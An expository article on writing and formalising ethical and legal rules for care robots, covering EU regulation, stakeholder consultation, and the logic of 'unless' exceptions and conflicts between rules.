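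Rules can only refer to things the robot can sense or do, so writing them often exposes missing capabilities. According to Calinescu and colleagues, research into the norms for ALMI's cooking task suggested four additions, based on beneficence and autonomy:

- a timer that signals the user's scheduled mealtime
- a way to notify the user
- a check on whether the user is busy with something the robot should not interrupt
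- a way to postpone the reminder.

The resulting rule is that the robot informs the user within ten minutes of the scheduled mealtime, unless the user is occupied, in which case it reminds them later. The reminder is based on beneficence and the exception on autonomy, since the user may be on the phone or praying. To follow the exception, the robot needs new abilities to detect that the user is busy and to postpone the reminder. If it could detect this but not postpone, it would have to skip the reminder to avoid interrupting, and the user might miss lunch. The finished rule sets no limit on how long the robot may wait, so a user who is busy all afternoon might still not eat.

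Similar reasoning is why ALMI can check whether a user who has fallen agrees to a call for help. Calinescu and colleagues add that teams may have to remove capabilities that raise unacceptable concerns. For example, if users refuse to have a camera in the bedroom, the dressing robot may be unable to tell whether someone is undressed. The team would then have to find another sensor or stop the robot from operating the curtains.

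Stakeholders may fail to agree on the rules, a necessary capability may be impossible or too expensive, or the robot may no longer be useful after the team removes the capabilities that people object to. Calinescu and colleagues say the team should cancel the project in any of these cases, which they call a "positive outcome" because it prevents a robot that violates norms from reaching anyone.

This rule is sensible for engineers but hard to rely on, because the company that paid for the robot would normally decide whether to cancel it, and has a financial reason to declare the remaining problems solved. Cancellation can also leave users worse off. A couple like Brenda and Brian Marquis, who cannot recruit enough carers, may prefer an imperfect robot to none. A team should therefore compare the robot with the care its users would otherwise receive, which may be very little.

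### What the law fixes in advance

Stakeholders cannot negotiate every point, because the law settles some of them. ALMI is meant for use in the European Union, so Calinescu and colleagues treat two EU laws as binding on it: the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

The AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. It would probably cover a companion robot that played on a lonely user's fear of abandonment to drain their savings, but would be unlikely to cover one that coaxed someone with dementia back to bed, because that does no significant harm. The ban therefore leaves most decisions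 about everyday persuasion to the people who write the robot's rules.

**Emotion recognition.** The dressing robot looks for distress in the user's voice and face. In 2022, Townsend and colleagues wrote a rule requiring it to tell the user this, citing the draft AI Act as a reason. The law now requires organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. Most of the Act's rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026.

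The duty does not cover private individuals who use a system for personal purposes, because the Act does not count them as "deployers". A care agency that places the robot in a client's home must inform the client, but a daughter who buys one for her father does not have to inform him. A manufacturer can close this gap by building the notice into the robot.

The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A care home is a workplace, so a robot there should avoid assessing the nurses' moods while it watches a resident for distress. These limits already matter for commercial products. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports that the Chinese company UBTech equips its new companion humanoids with a model that recognises more than 20 emotions.

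**High-risk duties.** The European Commission lists emotion recognition among the high-risk uses of AI. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, among other duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emotion recognition. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it may go on selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Companies might therefore hesitate to revise a robot's rules after the deadline, even when experience shows that they should.

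A care robot with motors and an arm will usually count as machinery. The July amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk duties for product safety. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. The French occupational-safety body Eurogip explains that manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. The change does not affect the duties on emotion recognition, which depend on what the system is used for.

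The trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves safeguards unsettled for two years. Manufacturers may use AI Act standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. They write about workers, such as a forklift driver whose AI-supported brake fails to recognise a colleague. The same delay affects someone at home whose robot uses AI to avoid hitting them, though general machinery safety law still applies.

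The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. Software has a safety function if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, but not if it only assists the user. ALMI's fall detection could therefore count as a safety component and its meal reminders not, even though both run on the same robot. A manufacturer cannot avoid the classification just by calling fall detection a convenience, because the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people.

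The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a trade guide for importers. The older Machinery Directive applies until then. The new regulation sets requirements for the psychological stress that working alongside a machine can cause. Where relevant, machines whose behaviour evolves through learning must also be able to tell people what they are about to do and why. For these machines, an explanation like the one in the curtain rule will become partly a legal requirement.

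The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives health data extra protection. An organisation needs a specific legal ground to use such data, must collect no more than it needs, and must assess the impact of high-risk processing before it begins. Townsend and colleagues turn the limit on collection directly into a rule for the dressing robot.

**Standards.** Three technical standards cover further ground, and companies may generally choose whether to follow them:

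- BS 8611, a British guide, helps designers assess ethical hazards such as deception and loss of trust in the same way that engineers assess physical ones.
- IEEE 7000 describes a process for finding out what stakeholders value and turning those values into design requirements. It does not prescribe which values should win.
- ISO 13482 sets safety requirements for personal care robots, mainly concerning physical hazards such as collisions and falls.

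A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's research service reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

| Requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act ban on exploiting vulnerability | Applies since February 2025 |
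| AI Act duty to disclose emotion recognition | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act high-risk duties for emotion recognition | Will apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Equivalent duties for AI in machinery | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| GDPR | Applies since May 2018 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Will apply from 20 January 2027; the older directive applies until then |
| BS 8611, IEEE 7000, ISO 13482 | Voluntary guidance and standards |

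These requirements set limits on manipulation, data use and physical danger, but they do not determine whether a robot should open the curtains for an undressed user, or how long it should wait before mentioning lunch again. The balance between well-being and other principles still depends mostly on who takes part in writing the rules.

### Who is consulted

Townsend and colleagues want a broad group to take part, including users, carers, health practitioners, advocacy groups, engineers, ethicists, lawyers, community leaders and members of the public. They argue that consultation makes the rules legitimate, but they do not claim that it will produce agreement, since discussion can also reveal deeper disagreements. Where people cannot agree, the team should record the conflict and adopt a policy for proceeding anyway. Townsend and colleagues do not specify a voting procedure or who chooses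 that policy. They also do not say which stakeholders took part in deriving the dressing robot's rules, so the example shows how the method works but not what a real group would decide.

De Sanctis and colleagues document their consultation in more detail. They wrote the rules for the rehabilitation robot themselves, then interviewed four academics individually about whether each rule was correct and effective, whether it matched the right principles and labels, and whether any rules were missing. They revised the rules after each interview but made the final decisions themselves, adopting a suggestion only when all the authors agreed.

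The interviews improved the rules. One rule governs the start of a training session, when the robot closes the door for patients who care about privacy. Its last exception originally covered physical discomfort. After the experts commented, the authors narrowed it to cases where the room is too warm and the robot asks permission to keep the door open. One expert then proposed two more rules to protect the patient's choice. If the patient agrees, the session starts with the door open. If the patient refuses, the robot closes the door and alerts a nurse, and the session does not start. The software defines too warm as 26°C or more, though some older patients might well disagree.

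The experts disagreed about a rule on sharing medical and training data. Under this rule, the robot shares a patient's data with someone who asks for it, unless the patient has not consented or the person is not authorised. De Sanctis and colleagues had linked this exception to autonomy. One expert objected that the consent requirement reflects a legal obligation and does not promote autonomy, while two others thought it preserved autonomy. De Sanctis and colleagues agreed with the first expert and now list the exception under privacy and explainability.

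The robot behaves the same way under either interpretation, but the choice between them affects how the rule can later be revised. If consent matters only because the law requires it, a team could drop the requirement when the law changes. If consent expresses the patient's authority over their own life, the team would also need a moral reason to drop the requirement.

The content of the rule supports the two experts who lost the argument. The GDPR allows some uses of health data without consent, for example when professionals need it to provide care, or when someone's life is at stake and they cannot consent. The robot's rule has no such exceptions, so the robot would refuse even an authorised nurse if the patient had not consented. Other laws may be stricter than the GDPR, but a rule that goes beyond its legal basis needs another justification, and autonomy is the obvious one.

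The four experts all worked in fields related to computer science and had published on SLEEC methods. De Sanctis and colleagues recruited them by convenience sampling, which means choosing people who are easy to reach. The researchers interviewed no patients. This matters for rules such as the one on mealtimes, which has the robot gently wake a sleeping patient to eat, unless the patient is in REM sleep, the stage in which most vivid dreaming occurs. The researchers record that waking the patient benefits health but reduces dignity. Experts in logic and software can check whether the rule is clear, but patients know much better whether being woken by a robot is a minor annoyance or a humiliation.

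Other projects have involved the people who would use the robots. ALMI's potential users and carers helped define its tasks, and ACCOMPANY's focus groups discussed conflicts between values. But agreeing that a robot should call for help after a fall doesn't settle what it should do if the person tells it not to. Users have the most to contribute on exceptions like this, because they determine when the robot will go against users' wishes.

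There is also a political argument for including disabled people in these decisions. The UN disability convention requires states to consult them closely, through their representative organisations, on laws and policies that concern them. The duty does not bind robot companies, but the reason for it still applies to them, since people without a disability often misjudge what life with one is like.

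Cognitive impairment makes participation harder but not impossible. Someone with mild dementia may be unable to understand a rule with two nested exceptions, but could watch a robot refuse to open the curtains and say what they think of the refusal. Engineers and other participants also misunderstand each other. Calinescu and colleagues observe that people without technical training sometimes propose rules that no robot could follow, while engineers overlook subtle points in the norms. They recommend teaching each group the basics of the other's field.

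Wider consultation also has limits. Each user may want a different curtain rule, and the people who attend workshops may be healthier and more confident than those who stay away. Adjusting the rules for each user after the robot arrives is a better way to handle some differences.

### Can any list of exceptions be long enough?

Even an ideal group of stakeholders would fail to foresee some situations. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that nobody can produce a set of rules that describes what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. His example was a faulty traffic light that shows red and green at once. Turing was answering an argument that humans cannot be machines, and he thought the lack of complete rules of conduct did not prove it. Townsend et al. and Calinescu et al. both accept that his remark applies to SLEEC rules.

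Moral particularism leads to a more radical objection. Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy hold that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another. Explaining a refusal to a user normally shows respect. But suppose a woman with dementia asks the robot to take her to her husband, who died years ago. Each time the robot explains why it can't, she hears of his death as if for the first time, so the fact that a reply explains the refusal becomes a reason against giving it. If every feature can reverse in this way, listing more exceptions will not solve the problem, because the principles behind the list are also unreliable.

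Townsend and colleagues reply that their rules are defeasible, meaning that each one holds by default but gives way to a good enough reason against it. People can keep adding exceptions as they discover new cases, and the case of the widow would become an exception to the rule about explanations. Townsend and colleagues do not aim for a complete rule, because one that listed every possible exception would be too long for anyone to learn or use. The philosopher John Horty, whose work on reasoning with defaults they draw on, doubts that anyone could write such a rule.

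The reply succeeds as a defence of writing rules. Hospitals and care homes also use incomplete protocols and revise them after something goes wrong, yet few people conclude that they should have none. Particularism is also a weaker objection to rules for a robot with a narrow job. A dressing robot in one person's bedroom meets far fewer kinds of situations than a person does in a lifetime, and most features of those situations will count for or against an action in the same way nearly every time.

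But the reply does not distinguish applying an existing exception from adding a new one. While the robot is running, an exception can cancel a rule only if somebody has already written it. Adding a new one requires a person to notice the failure, report it and change the software, which will take longest for the users who are least able to complain. A nurse who finds that a protocol does not fit can depart from it immediately, but a robot that follows only its rules will apply the default, and may do so every night until someone notices.

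Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a principle can be complete without listing every exception. It can cover the relevant exceptions in general terms, roughly by requiring that no other feature of the situation defeats the reason for acting. People can use such a principle because they can often recognise a defeating feature when they meet one, but a rule-following program can use it only if someone first specifies what counts as one. For robots, someone must therefore still spell out the exceptions that the general clause was meant to cover.

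A robot that contacts a human as a fallback whenever a situation looks unusual will make fewer bad decisions by default. This works only if the robot can tell that the situation is unusual, and the widow's question may sound like any other request. Incomplete rules are therefore easiest to accept where a mistake does little harm or a person will soon notice and correct it.

### When to stop adding exceptions

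The list can always grow, so a team needs a reason to stop adding to it. Townsend and colleagues suggest stopping when it is "sufficiently (and reasonably) obvious" that the rule needs no further detail, or when more work would not increase confidence in it. They compare this to the clause "That's it!", which the philosopher Richard Holton adds to moral arguments to assert that they leave out nothing relevant. A person reasoning about a single case can sometimes sensibly assert this, but a design team has to assert it in advance for thousands of cases it has not seen.

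The test also doesn't specify whose confidence counts. Engineers may be satisfied with the curtain rule after two exceptions when a user who lives opposite an office block is not. De Sanctis and colleagues were somewhat reassured that their last expert suggested only minor changes, but running out of comments shows only that a particular group has run out of ideas. A fourth specialist in the same field is likely to find less to change than the first did, and a diabetic patient interviewed fifth might have restarted the process.

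Automated checks can find conflicts among a team's rules and gaps in how those rules cover the concerns the team has listed, but they cannot find a concern that nobody mentioned. Four years after the original process appeared, Calinescu and colleagues still listed formal stopping criteria as an open problem.

A team could use the severity ratings from stage 5 to make its decision about when to stop less arbitrary. It might continue until no known concern has a high rating, then show the rules to users and carers who had no part in writing them. If they raise a severe problem, the team would resume work. This would not prove that the rules were complete, but it would give the team a reason to stop other than fatigue or a deadline. Somebody would still have to decide how severe is too severe, and users and manufacturers may well disagree.

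## How does an "unless" clause settle which principle wins?

Before a robot can apply a finished list of exceptions written in English, someone has to define what follows when several hold at once, for example when a patient is both asleep and in danger. Researchers who work on SLEEC rules have defined this in two ways, and some patients would get different care depending on which one the software uses.

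### From a sentence to a formula

SLEEC rules have the general form "if C₀ then O₀, unless C₁, in which case O₁", and so on for each exception the team has written. Each C is a condition, usually something the robot senses, such as a request to open the curtains. Each O is an obligation to do something or refrain from doing it.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate this form into propositional logic, which builds complex statements from simple ones with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". They start with the word "unless". "A unless B" allows both A and B to be true, so it differs from what logicians call an exclusive or, which requires exactly one of them to be true. Their example is "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". A listener may assume that Ana misses the meeting if she is in Rome, but the speaker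 can add that she might still join remotely without contradicting the original sentence. The assumption is therefore only a suggestion and not part of the sentence's meaning.

"The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" suggests that the robot never opens them for an undressed user. If the sentence meant this, the later exception for a distressed user would contradict it. Troquard and colleagues therefore adopt the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's weaker definition, under which "A unless B" means "if not B, then A". The phrase "in which case" then introduces what happens if B is true.

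For a rule with two exceptions, the translation gives three statements. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then":

```
C₀ ∧ ¬C₁        →  O₀
C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂   →  O₁
C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂    →  O₂
```

Likewise, in a longer rule, an exception determines the response when its condition and all earlier conditions are true but the next condition is false. The last exception determines the response when every condition is true.

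For the curtain rule, the formula gives these results:

| User asks | User is dressed | User is highly distressed | Robot's obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Open the curtains |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Open the curtains |
| Yes | No | No | Keep them closed and explain |
| Yes | No | Yes | Open the curtains |
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | None under this rule |

Troquard and colleagues also write the rule as a logic program. Each line has a conclusion on the left and the conditions that establish it on the right. With simplified names, the program is:

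```
open        :- asks, dressed.
open        :- asks, not dressed, distressed.
keep_closed :- asks, not dressed, not distressed.
explain     :- asks, not dressed, not distressed.
```

If the robot enters the facts "asks" and "distressed", the program concludes "open". In this kind of program, "not dressed" means the program cannot establish that the user is dressed, so a robot with no information about clothing treats the user as undressed.

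Other researchers also translate exceptions into ordinary conditions. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a normalised form of SLEEC rules that contains no "unless" clauses. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) want to replace "unless" in the rules themselves with a chain of "if", "else if" and "else", because they think Quine's definition causes inconsistencies when several exceptions follow one another. Under their chain for the curtain rule, the robot opens the curtains if the user is dressed, keeps them closed if the user is undressed but not highly distressed, and otherwise opens them. For a user who has asked, this agrees with the table, although it omits the explanation.

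However, Assadi and Inverardi's general pattern does not fit their own example. It tests the trigger C₀ first and considers C₁ only if C₀ is false. A robot programmed to follow it literally would open the curtains on every request and consider the exceptions only when nobody had asked. Their objection to "unless" is also weak against the formula above, because the "in which case" parts already specify a response for every combination of conditions.

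### Marking the principles in an exercise rule

The formula contains conditions and actions but no principles, which remain in the team's separate record of what each clause helps or harms. De Sanctis and colleagues kept such a record for the rehabilitation robot, whose rule S2 applies when a patient stops exercising during a training session:

| Clause | Response | Serves | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
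| Default | Show the next exercise after one minute | Beneficence | None marked |
| Unless the patient did too few repetitions | Encourage the patient | Beneficence | None marked |
| Unless the robot has already encouraged the patient | Ask on the screen how to continue | Autonomy, dignity | Beneficence |
| Unless the exercises have caused physical problems | Announce that the session is suspended and alert a nurse | Non-maleficence, dignity, explainability | Beneficence |

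Encouragement serves the patient's well-being. Asking how to continue gives up some of the benefit of exercise to respect the patient's choice. Suspending the session gives up the same benefit to prevent injury, so the conflict there is mainly between two parts of well-being.

De Sanctis and colleagues record no negative effect on autonomy when the robot encourages a patient who did too few repetitions, although the patient may have stopped on purpose.

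The robot's software only checks conditions and selects a clause. It does not use the marks and never compares autonomy with beneficence. A principle wins because the authors attached it to a clause and gave that clause a particular place in the list.

### Two readings of the same exceptions

Under the formula by Troquard and colleagues, an exception counts only if all the earlier exceptions also hold. This is the nested reading, because each exception sits inside the previous one. Under the last-true reading, the robot uses the last exception on the list whose condition is true, whether or not the earlier ones hold. Brackets show the difference:

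- **Nested:** O₀ unless C₁ in which case (O₁ unless C₂ in which case O₂)
- **Last-true:** (O₀ unless C₁ in which case O₁) unless C₂ in which case O₂

The two readings lead to the same action under the curtain rule. They select different clauses only when the user is dressed and highly distressed. In that case, the nested reading selects the default and the last-true reading selects the exception for distress, but both clauses open the curtains.

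The readings can differ in more cases when a rule has more exceptions. With n exceptions, they select the same clause in only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ combinations of true and false conditions, which is three out of four for two exceptions and four out of eight for three.

**The meal rule.** Rule S5 for the rehabilitation robot applies at mealtimes to a patient who is not yet ready to eat. By default, the robot reminds the patient to eat. It has three exceptions, in this order:

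1. If the patient is asleep, the robot wakes them gently, and alerts a nurse if this does not work within five minutes.
2. If the patient is in REM sleep, it lets them sleep and informs a nurse.
3. If the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, it alerts a nurse.

Suppose a patient is asleep but not in REM sleep, and is at risk of hypoglycaemia. Under the nested reading, the exception for sleep holds but the one for REM sleep does not, so the software never reaches the exception for hypoglycaemia and the robot wakes the patient gently. Under the last-true reading, the exception for hypoglycaemia is the last one that holds, so the robot alerts a nurse immediately.

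| Patient's state | Nested reading | Last-true reading |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, no risk | Remind | Remind |
| Awake, at risk | Remind | Alert a nurse |
| Asleep but not in REM, no risk | Wake gently | Wake gently |
| Asleep but not in REM, at risk | Wake gently | Alert a nurse |
| In REM sleep, no risk | Let sleep and inform a nurse | Let sleep and inform a nurse |
| In REM sleep, at risk | Alert a nurse | Alert a nurse |

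Under the nested reading, low blood sugar affects the robot's response only if the patient is in REM sleep. This makes little sense, since low blood sugar is also dangerous in other sleep stages and when the patient is awake. Waking the patient to eat may still help, and a nurse will hear about it if the patient doesn't wake up. But a patient who is awake and at risk gets only a reminder.

The placement of the brackets also decides which principle prevails for this patient, because the readings favour different ones. Gentle waking puts beneficence ahead of dignity, while De Sanctis and colleagues mark the alert for low blood sugar as serving non-maleficence.

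The nested and last-true readings also give different results for rule S2, the exercise rule. Under the nested reading, a patient who finishes all the repetitions but has physical problems gets the next exercise, because the exception for too few repetitions does not hold. Under the last-true reading, the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

| Patient's state | Nested reading | Last-true reading |
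|---|---|---|
| Finished the repetitions, has physical problems | Show the next exercise | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |
| Did too few, not yet encouraged, has physical problems | Encourage | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |
| Finished after encouragement, no physical problems | Show the next exercise | Ask how to continue |

De Sanctis and colleagues defend the order of the exceptions in S2 as proportionate. The robot encourages the patient before it considers physical problems, so it can tell a temporary lack of motivation from a real problem and avoid unnecessary interruptions. They add that the robot's main program, not the SLEEC rules, should deal with severe physical problems.

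This defence makes sense for someone who stops early for no obvious reason. It does not help the patient who finishes every repetition in pain, because a lack of motivation did not need to be ruled out. The last-true reading protects this patient, but it also makes someone who finishes after some encouragement answer a question on the screen before the next exercise, although nothing is wrong.

The order of the exceptions matters under both readings. Suppose the team swaps the two exceptions in the curtain rule, putting distress first and undress second. If the user is undressed and highly distressed, the curtains now stay closed under both readings, so privacy prevails where the original rule favoured the user's choice and psychological health. If the user is undressed but calm, the curtains still stay closed under the last-true reading. Under the nested reading they open, because the distress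 exception does not hold and the software never checks whether the user is undressed. The swap therefore reverses the nested reading's outcome for undressed users, whether distressed or calm.

### Which reading do the published rules use?

The prose and the formulas do not always match. Troquard and colleagues consistently use the nested reading in their main text. In a footnote, they give the other bracketing as an alternative and say a similar analysis would work for it, but they do not mention that switching to it can change what the robot has to do.

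De Sanctis and colleagues' code follows the nested reading, because it selects an exception only if all the earlier conditions hold. Many readers would take their explanation to mean the last-true reading. They write that the software goes through the exceptions from top to bottom and that the last one takes priority, and in their worked example the final exception applies because its condition is the last true one. However, every condition in that example is true, so both readings give the same answer.

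The contradiction is plainer in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026), which implements each exception as a layer of code that the robot switches on when the situation calls for it. The text defines the active exception as the last one whose condition holds, but the formula also requires all the earlier conditions to hold. The difference affects even the paper's version of the curtain rule, in which the robot warns a distressed user before opening the curtains. If the user is dressed and distressed, the robot gives the warning under the text's definition but not under the formula.

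In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (2025), Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues at the University of York define a language for SLEEC rules that uses the last-true reading. In one example, a firefighting drone must sound an alarm when it starts filming. If a person is nearby, it must fly home instead. If the temperature is above 35°C, which suggests a fire, the rule requires nothing. Their formal definition tests the temperature first, so on a hot day with nobody nearby, the drone need not sound the alarm. Under the nested reading, it would have to. Calinescu and colleagues, some of whom helped to develop the York language, also write that the outermost exception determines the response.

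This creates a risk for anyone who moves rules between tools. De Sanctis and colleagues base their syntax on the York language but use the nested formula to evaluate the rules. A team could check S5 with the York tools, find that the robot always alerts a nurse about low blood sugar, and then install the rule on a robot that uses the nested formula and sometimes doesn't send the alert.

Ordinary English allows either reading. The nested reading suits an exception that only qualifies the one before it, as REM sleep qualifies sleep. The last-true reading is better for an independent danger such as low blood sugar, because a team can put that danger last in the list and know it will take priority.

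Teams can avoid the problem by using the York language's curly brackets to show which part of a rule an exception applies to, which lets them write a nested rule when they want one. They can also word the conditions so that both readings give the same result. In S5, this means adding "or at risk of hypoglycaemia" to the exceptions for sleep and REM sleep. Every earlier condition is then true whenever the patient is at risk, so the robot alerts a nurse under both readings.

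Replacing "unless" with "else if" would also remove the ambiguity, but the lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists who helped Getir Yaman and colleagues design their language strongly preferred "unless". They found rules with several exceptions easier to read that way. A team could keep "unless" and check each rule against a table like the one for S5, which a nurse can correct without knowing logic.

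### How hard is it to derive an obligation?

The translated formula is longer than the original rule because each line repeats earlier conditions. Troquard and colleagues show that its length grows at most with the square of the rule's length. The curtain rule's three conditions appear a total of eight times in the formula. A rule with ten exceptions has 11 conditions, and they appear 76 times. A computer can easily handle formulas of this size.

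Reasoning about a whole set of rules can be much harder. Suppose a team wants to know whether its rules always require the robot to alert a nurse when a patient is in pain. Troquard and colleagues prove that questions of this kind are coNP-complete. A problem is in the class coNP if there is a quick way to verify a "no" answer. Here, the team can verify a "no" with one counterexample, a situation in which the patient is in pain and all the rules hold but the robot has no obligation to alert a nurse. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

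The proof uses 3-SAT, a standard computer science problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, such as "p or q or r". Each clause is equivalent to a small SLEEC rule, "if not p then r, unless q". A general method for deriving obligations could therefore also solve any 3-SAT problem. The result holds even when every condition and obligation is a single statement or its negation, so simplifying the clauses does not remove the difficulty.

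Many computer scientists used to assume that 3-SAT requires exponential time, which is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number of variables. The result by Troquard and colleagues still stands, because coNP-completeness does not depend on the hypothesis. The refutation has had no practical effect on robots so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still amounts to an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

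Troquard and colleagues also identify an easier case. If every condition is negative, such as "not dressed", and every obligation is positive, such as "open", a computer can derive obligations in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Swapping true and false throughout turns the rules into Horn clauses, which a program can solve without guessing by repeatedly drawing the conclusions that follow from the known facts.

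They call such restrictions drastic, but some rules fit after rewording. The curtain rule fits if the team describes a request as "not silent" and high distress as "not calm". The method fails when the rules need both the positive and negative forms of a condition. For example, it fails for the rehabilitation robot's door rules, because one applies when the patient agrees to leave the door open and another when the patient does not.

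The robot itself usually has a simpler task. If it has already determined which conditions are true, it can go through each rule and read off the response. The hard questions arise mainly for designers, who have to consider every possible situation in advance. Getir Yaman and colleagues expect their rule sets to be small, with tens of rules rather than hundreds for a typical robot.

### Priorities between rules

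The order of the exceptions ranks responses within one rule, but the formula cannot rank separate rules. Calinescu and colleagues needed such a ranking for ALMI. One of its rules briefly forbids the robot from calling for help when a fallen user refuses help, and another requires a call after a smoke alarm. In their account of the robot's software, the smoke alarm has higher priority, but the written rules do not include this ranking.

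Default logic makes priorities explicit. In John Horty's version, on which the York language also draws, a default states that one fact is a reason for a conclusion. A separate ranking states which defaults are stronger. A default determines the outcome if its fact holds and no stronger default that also applies supports an incompatible conclusion. The curtain rule becomes three defaults, from weakest to strongest:

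1. A request is a reason to open the curtains.
2. A request from an undressed user is a reason to keep them closed.
3. A request from a highly distressed user is a reason to open them.

Under this approach, the meal rule treats sleep as a reason to wake the patient and low blood sugar as a reason to alert a nurse. The two actions are compatible, so neither reason defeats the other and the robot does both, as a sensible carer probably would. Neither reading of "unless" can produce this result, because an "unless" clause always replaces the earlier response, even when the robot could carry out both.

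If a team cannot agree whether privacy or autonomy matters more in some situation, default logic also lets it record both defaults without ranking them. The logic then allows either outcome, whereas a SLEEC rule must specify one. In Horty's system, the ranking can depend on reasons, so a team could write that privacy matters more in a shared ward than in a private bedroom. A defeated reason also stays on record as a reason, which fits Ross's view that a duty still matters when another outweighs it. In the translated formula, the defeated obligation does not follow.

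The team still has to specify which actions are incompatible, or the robot might speak a mealtime reminder to a patient while also trying to let them sleep. When two unranked reasons conflict, the robot needs some other way to choose. Troquard and colleagues argue that specialised logics are valuable for complex norms, but that classical logic is enough for SLEEC rules and lets engineers use widely available software. Their argument is convincing for a short rule that seldom changes, but less so for a set of rules that people revise often, because someone has to work each new priority into the existing exceptions by hand.

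### Duties after a violation

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It distinguishes what ought to be true from what is true, so it can describe a robot that ought to have kept the curtains closed but opened them. The standard version also excludes direct contradictions, such as being obliged both to open the curtains and not to open them.

The translation by Troquard and colleagues does not exclude these contradictions automatically. It uses one variable for the obligation to open the curtains and another for the obligation not to. The software treats the two as unrelated, so both can be true unless the designer adds a statement that forbids it. De Sanctis and colleagues add such a statement for the rehabilitation robot, so that their software can detect a demand to open and close the door at the same time.

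Deontic logicians also study duties that arise when someone breaks another duty. For example, a robot should keep the curtains closed while the user is undressed, but if it opens them by mistake, it should close them and tell the user. An "unless" clause expresses this badly. Under the rule "keep the curtains closed, unless they are open, in which case close them and tell the user", the original duty disappears as soon as the robot breaks it, so opening the curtains doesn't count as a violation.

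Standard deontic logic has trouble with these duties too. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave an example in which a man ought to help his neighbours, ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and ought not to tell them if he does not go. He does not go. The obvious ways of writing these four statements in standard deontic logic either produce a contradiction or make one statement follow from another, although in English they are independent. Later systems deal with this by treating conditional obligations differently, for example by ranking situations from best to worst and picking out the best of those still possible.

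In the York language, the word "otherwise" introduces a substitute action for when a deadline is missed. In one example, when the firefighting drone starts filming near a person, it must sound its alarm within two seconds, and otherwise fly home. Under the formal definition by Getir Yaman and colleagues, flying home satisfies the rule, so a drone with a broken loudspeaker could miss the deadline on every flight and still comply. A care robot with a similar rule could fail every day to wake a patient, call a nurse each time and never register a violation. The care home would have to count the failures separately.

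## How can conflicts and gaps in the rules be found before the robot is used?

A program can search a robot's rules for faults while the robot is still being designed, so designers can find these faults much earlier than if they waited for the robot to fail in a care home.

ALMI's emergency rules contain two such faults, although each rule looks sensible on its own. Calinescu and colleagues number the rules R2 and R3:

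- **R2:** When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls emergency support within two minutes.
- **R3:** When the user is lying on the floor, the robot calls emergency support within four minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes.

R2 and the default in R3 protect the user's health. The exception in R3 protects autonomy.

### No permitted moment to call

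Suppose the user falls and tells the robot not to call anyone. One minute later, the smoke alarm goes off.

```
Minutes after the fall    0     1     2     3     4     5
R3 forbids a call         |=======================|
R2 requires a call              |===========|
```

R2 requires a call between minute 1 and minute 3, but R3 forbids one until minute 4, so the robot will break a rule whatever it does.

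If the alarm sounds *t* minutes after the fall, R2 gives the robot until minute *t* + 2 to call. That deadline is later than minute 4 only if *t* is greater than 2, so the robot cannot obey both rules if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after a refused call. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot can obey both by calling between minutes 4 and 5, but someone lying in a smoky flat then waits an extra minute for help. In their discussion, Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as three minutes instead of four, which would limit the conflict to alarms in the first minute.

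The second fault arises even without a fire. An unconscious person cannot assent, so R3 forbids the call, just as it would if the person had refused. After four minutes the rules permit a call but do not require one, so the robot may never call an ambulance for the people who most need it.

### What the repair gives up

Calinescu and colleagues repair both faults by rewriting R3. The robot still calls within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, unless the user is responsive and does not assent, in which case it must not call for one minute.

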